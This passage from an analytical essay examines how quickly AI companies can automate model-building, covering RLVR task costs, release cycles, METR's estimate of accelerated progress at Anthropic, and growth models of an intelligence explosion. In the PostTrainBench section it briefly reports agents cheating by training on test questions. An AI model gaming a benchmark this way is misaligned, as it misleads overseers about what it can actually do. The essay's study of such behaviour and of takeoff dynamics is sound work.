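5. It checks that the result hasn't lost old skills or become unsafe, adapts it to run cheaply on the available chips, and releases it.

The new model then works on the next gap. If it is also better at writing tasks and code, the next round should go better too, which makes the process a form of self-improvement.

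Step 3 also has to remove tasks that are much too easy or too hard, because in RLVR the model learns only from the difference between better and worse attempts. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, 16 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85, and the model then learns nothing from them. To train a skill far beyond the model's present level, a company therefore needs a series of tasks, each a little harder than the last.

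People still did much of this at the end of 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described companies paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers for particular skills. He compared this to the old expert systems, into which people had to enter specialists' knowledge by hand, and took it as a sign that the models still lack the core of human learning.

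### Room for a billion tasks

Nesov's estimate of how many tasks a company could use starts from one gigawatt of computing, which costs about $12 billion a year:

- $12 billion ÷ 4 = $3 billion for three months
- $3 billion ÷ $10 per million tokens = 300 trillion tokens
- 20,000 tokens per attempt × 16 attempts ≈ 300,000 tokens per task
- 300 trillion ÷ 300,000 = 1 billion tasks

Nesov doubts that any company has that many different tasks. At an hour each, experts would need half a million working years to write a billion, so AI would have to write them. Nesov thinks having AI write the tasks would make models more self-sufficient and even out their abilities, which are now excellent in some subjects and oddly poor in related ones.

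The estimate leaves out the cost of updating the weights, and it assumes short tasks. An agent that writes five million tokens in a working day would use 80 million on 16 attempts at a day-long task, which leaves room for fewer than four million such tasks. Long tasks also slow training down, and more chips can't fix this because they mostly allow more attempts at once. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes a little over three minutes and one of five million takes about 14 hours. If each update to the weights waits for a fresh batch of attempts, eight weeks of training allow about 24,000 updates with the shorter attempts and 97 with the longer ones. Developers can reduce this delay by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model began.

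If task-writing is automated, a company could in principle teach its models any skill that a program or another model can grade. Nesov is willing to call the company and its models together artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. This combined system could learn almost anything, but it would have to wait for the next model to learn it deeply.

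One critic sees no important difference between an AI that learns through a general continual-learning algorithm and one that trains on environments built by other AIs, as long as the process works quickly and cheaply. That seems right, so the remaining disagreement is about how quickly the process works.

### Why removing people may not help much

Take an invented cycle of 12 weeks, with two for finding gaps and preparing tasks, eight for training, and two for testing and release. If AI removes every delay that people cause, the eight weeks of training remain:

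12 ÷ 8 = 1.5

| Change | Length of cycle (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves the human part | 10 | 1.2 |
| AI removes the human part | 8 | 1.5 |
| Training takes half as long, people as slow as now | 8 | 1.5 |
| AI removes the human part and training takes half as long | 4 | 3 |

The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers now use AI to produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

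How much faster the loop would run without people depends on the share of the cycle that goes to training, which the companies don't publish. If training took four of the 12 weeks, removing people would make the loop three times as fast. Some evidence suggests that the other steps are already short. According to a press report in late March 2026, OpenAI's next base model, code-named Spud, had only recently finished pretraining. OpenAI released that model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, though Nesov at first thought a month was too little time for it to be the same one. So everything after pretraining, including the first round of RLVR, can take little more than a month.

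Models are also quickly taking over some of the remaining human work. In an investor video that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says moving Claude to chips from a new manufacturer used to take dozens of engineers several months. He says that in 2026 the company's Mythos model did it for AMD chips in three days with almost no help.

### Ways around the wait

The length of a training run is partly a choice. A compute multiplier of four would cut eight weeks of training on the same chips to two. Companies usually keep the run long to get a better model, because their rivals do the same. But an automated company that cared more about starting the next cycle sooner could choose a shorter run, though it could use each multiplier only once. Nesov's cycle time therefore isn't a fixed property of current methods.

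Experiments on small models let research continue while the big model trains. Over 1,300 one-hour experiments can run one after another in eight weeks, and any copy of the AI can read the results. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

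Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Small experiments greatly speed up the search for ideas, but testing them at full size takes as long as before.

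Faster chips shorten a training run of a given size, but so far companies have mostly used them to train larger models. Doing several runs at once helps even less. With four overlapping 12-week runs, a company could release a model every three weeks, but a lesson from the newest model would still take the full 12 weeks to become a trained skill. On the same hardware, each run would also get only a quarter of the chips.

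The best way around the wait may be to keep one base model and update it often. RLVR doesn't need a new pretraining run, so a company can keep training the same base and release a new version whenever it has improved enough. In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, a slow learner with a 60-day cycle only kept pace with a human field. Updates every four weeks would make it about twice as fast, a modest gain next to the factor of 38 for an AI that learned overnight. Nesov would presumably add that a base model of a given size can gain only so much from RLVR before the company needs a bigger one.

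Better research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, doesn't shorten a cycle but can make each cycle yield more progress. To measure models' taste, Anthropic collected 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models had improved at spotting a bad direction, but the second set suggests that good researchers' best decisions were still much better than theirs.

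### How often new models arrive

Anthropic released its Opus models in May, August and November 2025, then in February and April 2026, and Fable 5 followed in June. The gap shrank from about three months to about two. OpenAI's releases came even closer together, and the dates at which their training data ends show which ones were really new:

| Model | Release | Training data up to |
|---|---|---|
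| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | September 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | December 2025 |

Nesov infers that GPT-5.1 still used an old base model, perhaps the one OpenAI made for GPT-4o in 2024, and that GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shared a newer one. He thinks OpenAI deliberately releases each base model with only a little RLVR at first and then trains it further, so that the next one doesn't look like a sudden jump. GPT-5.6 came out in July (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*), and GPT-6 Astra was available by September.

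OpenAI released a new version every one to three months, but a new base model only every four or five months, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and probably Astra. Before that, if Nesov is right about GPT-5.1, OpenAI's main models had used the same base for about a year and a half.

Gaps between releases understate the delay that matters for Nesov, because a company trains the next model while it is still selling the current one. As a rough check, the table shows that the newest of GPT-5.2's training text was a little over three months old at release, and the newest of GPT-5.5's was nearly five months old. Tasks for RLVR can be added later than pretraining text, so models can learn some lessons sooner. Nesov's figure of weeks to months for a model to learn a lasting lesson still fits the best models of 2026.

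### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. In its October filing to go public, Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for September.

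The amount of code per engineer has grown even faster. It was eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times in the third. Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and the later figure must overstate it far more. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons that if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a fixed limit. If coding originally took half of an engineer's time, output could at most double. Growth far beyond that means that the other work also got faster, or that engineers now produce code they once wouldn't have bothered to write. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the second explanation to show why productivity might less than double even if AI writes 90% of the code.

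Anthropic's staff surveys have similar problems. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) had objected that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed, and people's poor record at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

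A more useful measure is the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the percentages themselves deserve some distrust. The increase over those six months is stronger evidence, unless the rating models became much more lenient in that time.

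PostTrainBench tests a small version of the loop. An agent gets a small base model, a single chip and ten hours to train the model to score as well as possible on one benchmark. In PostTrainBench's own results from early 2026, models trained by the best agent averaged 23%, while versions trained by the models' developers averaged 51%. On one test of using software tools, an agent beat the developers by 89% to 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. The best agents have since become much stronger, so these scores are a better guide to early 2026 than to the end of the year.

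In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, the company published an account of how its researchers use agents. In a chart that Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. If all of it went on output tokens at $10 per million, $600 would buy 60 million tokens a day, enough for about a dozen agents working full days. This spending is consistent with OpenAI having something like an automated intern, but it doesn't establish how much an agent can do without direction.

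### Twice the old pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks until late October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

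*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Most of the tasks behind the index have clear right answers, so the pace on messier work could differ. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

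Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher value plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

A doubling is more than the 1.5-fold speedup that removing people from the hypothetical 12-week cycle would allow. The release dates suggest that the rest may come from more progress per release. If Anthropic's cycle shrank from three months to two, that alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and each release would need to add about a third more progress than before to reach a doubling. This calculation is crude, but a loop can clearly gain from better cycles as well as shorter ones.

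How much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress depends on how well faster work substitutes for compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through more productive staff would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or around fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. On either figure, most of the extra labour doesn't translate into faster progress, presumably because compute and time for experiments are limited.

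### Ahead of Nesov's dates?

If the share of research that Claude leads followed a smooth S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it would pass 90% in about February 2027, a year before Nesov's range begins. Such a curve is a poor forecast because the last work AI takes over is likely to be the hardest, and because leading a piece of work under supervision falls short of building a whole model alone. OpenAI's goal of March 2028 is just inside Nesov's range.

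Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic says in its filing only that it may soon reach that threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast takeoff. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the evidence then available wasn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The METR study improves on that evidence, but it covers only one company and one year.

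Automated model-building seems likely to arrive at the early end of Nesov's range or before it. This would make the slow regime start sooner, but wouldn't by itself show that it would be short. A company whose progress has doubled because AI writes its code and runs its experiments is still improving models one after another. Cotra's extrapolation depends on each doubling making the next one come sooner, while Nesov expects the gains to level off once most of the remaining time is spent on training. Evidence from one year in which AI was taking over people's work can't show which is right, since both predict a speed-up at this stage.

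### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he notes that an intelligence explosion needs a self-improvement loop that closes, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will use up so much of the gain that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

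One source of friction is that agents can lower a single error measure, as Karpathy's autoresearch did, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which a developer must reach without making the model worse at other tasks. He therefore expects progress on PostTrainBench to become misleading very quickly. As a PhD student, he saw researchers get excited about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, but it never changed his job.

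Lambert also doubts that more agents help much. Copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct the agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Managers also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Lambert expects people to keep making that decision.

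Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to turn 10,000 agents on one problem, but about six months later OpenAI did so with the Navier–Stokes equations. Agents can also assign tasks to one another, so they need not share a human manager's limits. His point about narrow targets holds up better, because mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is evidence against friction already cancelling the gains in 2026. But the friction Lambert describes would get worse as the number of agents grew, so it could still cancel them later.

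Lambert and Anthropic hold similar views on the question Nesov cares about. Lambert worries that a much faster industry will make progress in directions it already knows without producing a paradigm shift such as continual learning. Anthropic, which has reason to be optimistic, says something similar about the present. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude excels at this routine work, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from it. If so, the slow regime could still bring very rapid improvement.

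### Imitation and the price of practice

One argument, made on LessWrong in 2023, is that an intelligence explosion (or "foom") may be hard to achieve with language models. A model trained to imitate human text learns to simulate people, and nobody has written text at the level of a mind far smarter than ours. To get further, the smartest available models would have to write a new internet's worth of text to train their successors.

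On the post's assumptions, a model k times smarter needs k times as many parameters, and so k times as much training text. Each word of that text also takes k times as much computation to generate, so the total computation rises with k². If the company's computing power has grown only k-fold, each generation takes k times as long as the one before, and progress slows. The author admitted choosing a growth rate for computing power that gave an interesting result.

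People who replied at the time pointed out that a model can learn from checked results as well as from text. Verifying a proof is much easier than finding one, so a model could practise on mathematics and learn from the proofs that passed. RLVR works this way. The proofs of 2026 show that models trained with it can go beyond anything people had written, so imitation does not set a ceiling on what models can do. Another person argued that AIs running at high speed would discover the architectures of the distant future within months, but Nesov now doubts this.

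In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales very poorly. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it was allowed to reason 100 times longer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining, would need a million times as much reinforcement learning.

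Companies could ignore this while reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two use equal amounts, doing ten times as much raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over. That would seriously limit the prosaic loop, since a company whose compute triples every year can multiply its reinforcement learning by ten only about once every two years.

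Ord's curves, however, measure improvement at one kind of problem as training on it increases. A loop that fills gaps would spread its billion tasks over skills the model hardly has, and gains usually come fastest early in training on a skill. The curves also hold the method and the base model fixed. In the year after Ord wrote, companies moved to much larger base models, and Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. His estimate could still hold for any single model, because better base models may have made up for poor returns from further training on tasks. If they did, the loop's largest gains depend on new pretraining runs, which are its slowest part.

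## What growth models say about a slow feedback loop

A feedback loop with slow steps can still accelerate if each cycle improves the next one enough. Economists have studied such loops for decades, because an economy that uses its technology to find better technology is one. Their equations give the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up, and a recent extension accounts for the delay between one AI model and the next.

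### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI can do with a fixed amount of compute. The simplest model makes the speed of improvement depend only on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the starting speed, and r sets how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every month, however good the AI gets. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows exponentially. Between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to do that, so the date only marks a point by which factors outside the model must be limiting growth.

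Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months and r is 0.5, the second takes a little over four months and the third takes six. If r is 1.5, the second takes about two months, the third takes one and a half, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about ten months.

The exponent has a standard derivation, from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

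dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of discovery by only 74%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so percentage growth keeps falling. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that technology had supported an exponentially growing population, and so more and more researchers.

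Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how automated researchers change this. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute C times the efficiency A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed compute, r is therefore 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, which means each improvement adds more research labour than the next one requires. Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because the AIs only become more numerous. If they also became smarter, progress could be faster.

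### Estimates of the return to research

Several papers use r for the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. I will call that quantity the return to research and keep r for the exponent. In Jones's terms, the return to research is λ/β, so it passes 1 exactly when r does. If no effort is duplicated, r = 2 − 1/(return to research).

The best-known estimates of the return are in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers, so that the same chips can then run two AIs. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5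 months, and progress slows down. If it takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and keep getting shorter until the model reaches a singularity after eight months.

For real software, Eth and Davidson mostly rely on estimates by Epoch AI, which compare efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. The last two columns of the table convert each return into r and the length of each doubling relative to the previous one, assuming no duplicated effort.

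| Field | Return to research | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.71 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 1.75 | 0.59 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight, but the plausible range there is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out much of the gain from better training after pretraining and from entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all of this progress while their computers were getting faster, whereas a software explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range corresponds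 to an r from 0 to 1.5, which includes both linear growth and a singularity.

Even a feedback loop that fizzles out could produce fast progress at first. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

The data behind such estimates are poor. A count of researchers in one field leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections in every transformer, which came from image recognition. Efficiency figures are usually averages over many years, so they can't show whether returns were rising or falling. Jones's equation also sets no limit on parallel research, so with enough researchers, human or AI, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. This ignores the serial depth that Nesov's argument depends on.

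The most useful next step is to experiment, because better statistics on the same history probably won't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieves. To save money, the experiment could use AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

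### Two calibrations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop from productivity reports. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, those seven points would have to make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so seven points make research slightly less than twice as productive. The remaining growth in research effort has to come from more people and chips.

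They add that the 9% has been rising. But the 15% may be too low, because the companies' research effort now includes far more AI labour than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has more than tripled in a year and efficiency has only tripled, the return is below 1 and the loop needs more than 15% per point.

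*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, of which AI can do only some. It drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. In the paper's model, better efficiency lets the company run more AI labour on the tasks AI can already do, while better capability lets AI do more of the tasks.

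Neither automating more tasks nor improving efficiency is enough by itself. In Tadepalli's model, if people must still do a share h of the tasks, research speed has a ceiling even with unlimited AI labour. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks substitute for each other, the ceiling is about h^(−2.56) times the speed people could reach alone. If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast. If AI can do 90% of them, the ceiling rises to several hundred times, but a fixed stock of chips then has to cover many more tasks, so getting near the ceiling requires better efficiency.

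An explosion therefore requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is close to even odds, so it is less informative than the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, as it was in 80% of the simulations. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute and time for experiments and training, which are the delays that matter most to Nesov.

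### Whether researchers can replace chips

If AI researchers become abundant while compute stays fixed, progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can keep making progress by adding researchers alone, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits useful research effort, however many researchers there are.

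*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, that would suggest compute and labour are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well within the range that allows an intelligence explosion.

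But leading models grew enormously in those years, and so did the cost of an experiment at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the research input is the number of such experiments a company can afford. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

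| Data used | σ, all compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate below 1. The main estimates rest on only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio were constant, but with so much disagreement about a single year, nobody outside the companies can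 know how the ratio changed over time.

The threshold at 1 also matters less in practice than in the long run. If compute and labour start out equally important, a σ of 0.5 means that infinitely many researchers could at most double useful research effort. With a σ of 0.89, the ceiling is about 300 times the starting level, so a company could make a great deal of progress before reaching it.

At a σ of exactly 1, labour has no such ceiling, but each addition to it contributes less. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, an explosion requires a return above 3 rather than 1. That is near the top of Eth and Davidson's range before they adjust for fixed hardware.

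### Why the length of a cycle matters

In all of these equations, each small improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Real models arrive one after another, and an improvement that has to wait for the next training run can't speed up the current one. Ord therefore lets A improve in steps and calls the time between them the generation time. A would have to go through infinitely many generations to reach infinity by some date, which is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total.

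Suppose the first cycle takes three months. If each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … months, which never exceeds six, so a singularity is possible. If instead the second cycle takes a half of three months, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the cycles also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. About 30 cycles fit into the first year, 1,670 into the first two years and 91,000 into the first three. The number of completed cycles is finite at any date, so there is no singularity.

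The gain per cycle hardly affects this result. Ord's example of a loop that multiplies A by 2^A each cycle has no singularity if its generation times shrink as 1/n, while a loop with shrinking gains can have one if its generation times shrink slightly faster.

A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. The table shows how A grows over the years, starting from 1, if every cycle takes three months.

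| Gain per cycle | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the starting level | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% of the current level | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 100% of the current level | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 10% at first, rising in proportion to A | 1.6 | 3.2 | 20 | 26 million |

The last row is the stepwise version of r = 2. Without the wait between models, A would reach infinity after two and a half years. With the wait, A is only 6 at that point, but it is in the millions 18 months later. Nesov's slow regime therefore requires modest gains per cycle as well as long cycles.

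Ord thinks generation times will probably stop falling at some minimum. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades. If cycles halve in length from three months to a minimum of one week, and each adds 10% to A, then A grows 142-fold in every later year, compared with 1.5-fold a year at three-month cycles. Growth would be exponential again, at this faster rate, until A approached some upper limit.

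This analysis also implies that early measurements can't establish whether a singularity lies ahead. If the monthly growth rate of some measure rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, the usual equation would suggest a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reach infinity. The outcome depends on the whole future course of growth, so Ord suggests that companies report their generation times as well.

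The choice of capability measure also matters. Tadepalli derives the return for capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ord notes that this horizon could go to infinity while the AI still lacked continual learning. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow for a "narrow" acceleration in skills such as optimizing code. Such a software explosion could leave in place the slow way of learning that Nesov describes, at least until the AI used its new skills to replace it.

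### Davidson on retraining

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson considered the wait for new models a year before Nesov and Ord did. He argues that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of improving the model.

On his central estimate, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, which corresponds to an r of 1.2. With retraining, the company has to use one more doubling to halve the training time. Needing six doublings instead of five lowers r only to about 1.17, so progress still accelerates, but takes roughly 20% longer to do so. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two and lowers r from 2 to 1.5.

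The delay is much larger in Davidson's spreadsheet models, which start when AI has just taken over AI research and progress is about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until capability goes to infinity.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
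| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is larger here because training runs are still long when the explosion begins, whereas the simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening them all along. Davidson, who calls the work a rough note, concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research.

This is a good reply to the claim that retraining must stop an explosion, but it leaves out part of Nesov's problem. In the spreadsheet, half of the compute retrains the AI continuously, so the AI becomes a better researcher every day without waiting for a finished model. Both calculations also let training times shrink towards zero. Training time for reinforcement learning on day-long tasks can't shrink that far, so Ord's minimum generation time seems more realistic. With such a minimum, Davidson's scenario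 would have no singularity, but growth would still be faster than exponential because r stays above 1.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI might reach human intelligence, but questions whether anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such growth afterwards. His example of this growth is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

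Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that a period of accelerating growth isn't enough. A well-known 1960 model fitted to the world's accelerating population growth predicted an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed.

Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that using AI to do the research would not change this, because the problems themselves get harder.

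Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but Jones's equation already includes this as β. Growth in the toy model with the papers explodes even though each doubling takes 50% more work than the last. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, and the estimates for software don't show this.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. The low estimates of σ and the minimum generation time are both bottlenecks of this kind. Forethought considered whether the supply of training data is a similar limit and doubts that it would stop an acceleration. Even a tenfold limit doesn't guarantee a slow regime, because, as Ord notes, progress at ten times the human pace would bring a decade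 of advances every year.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and according to Ord, the same chess programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The comparison therefore can't show that progress is slow in absolute terms, though it does show that r depends on what A measures.

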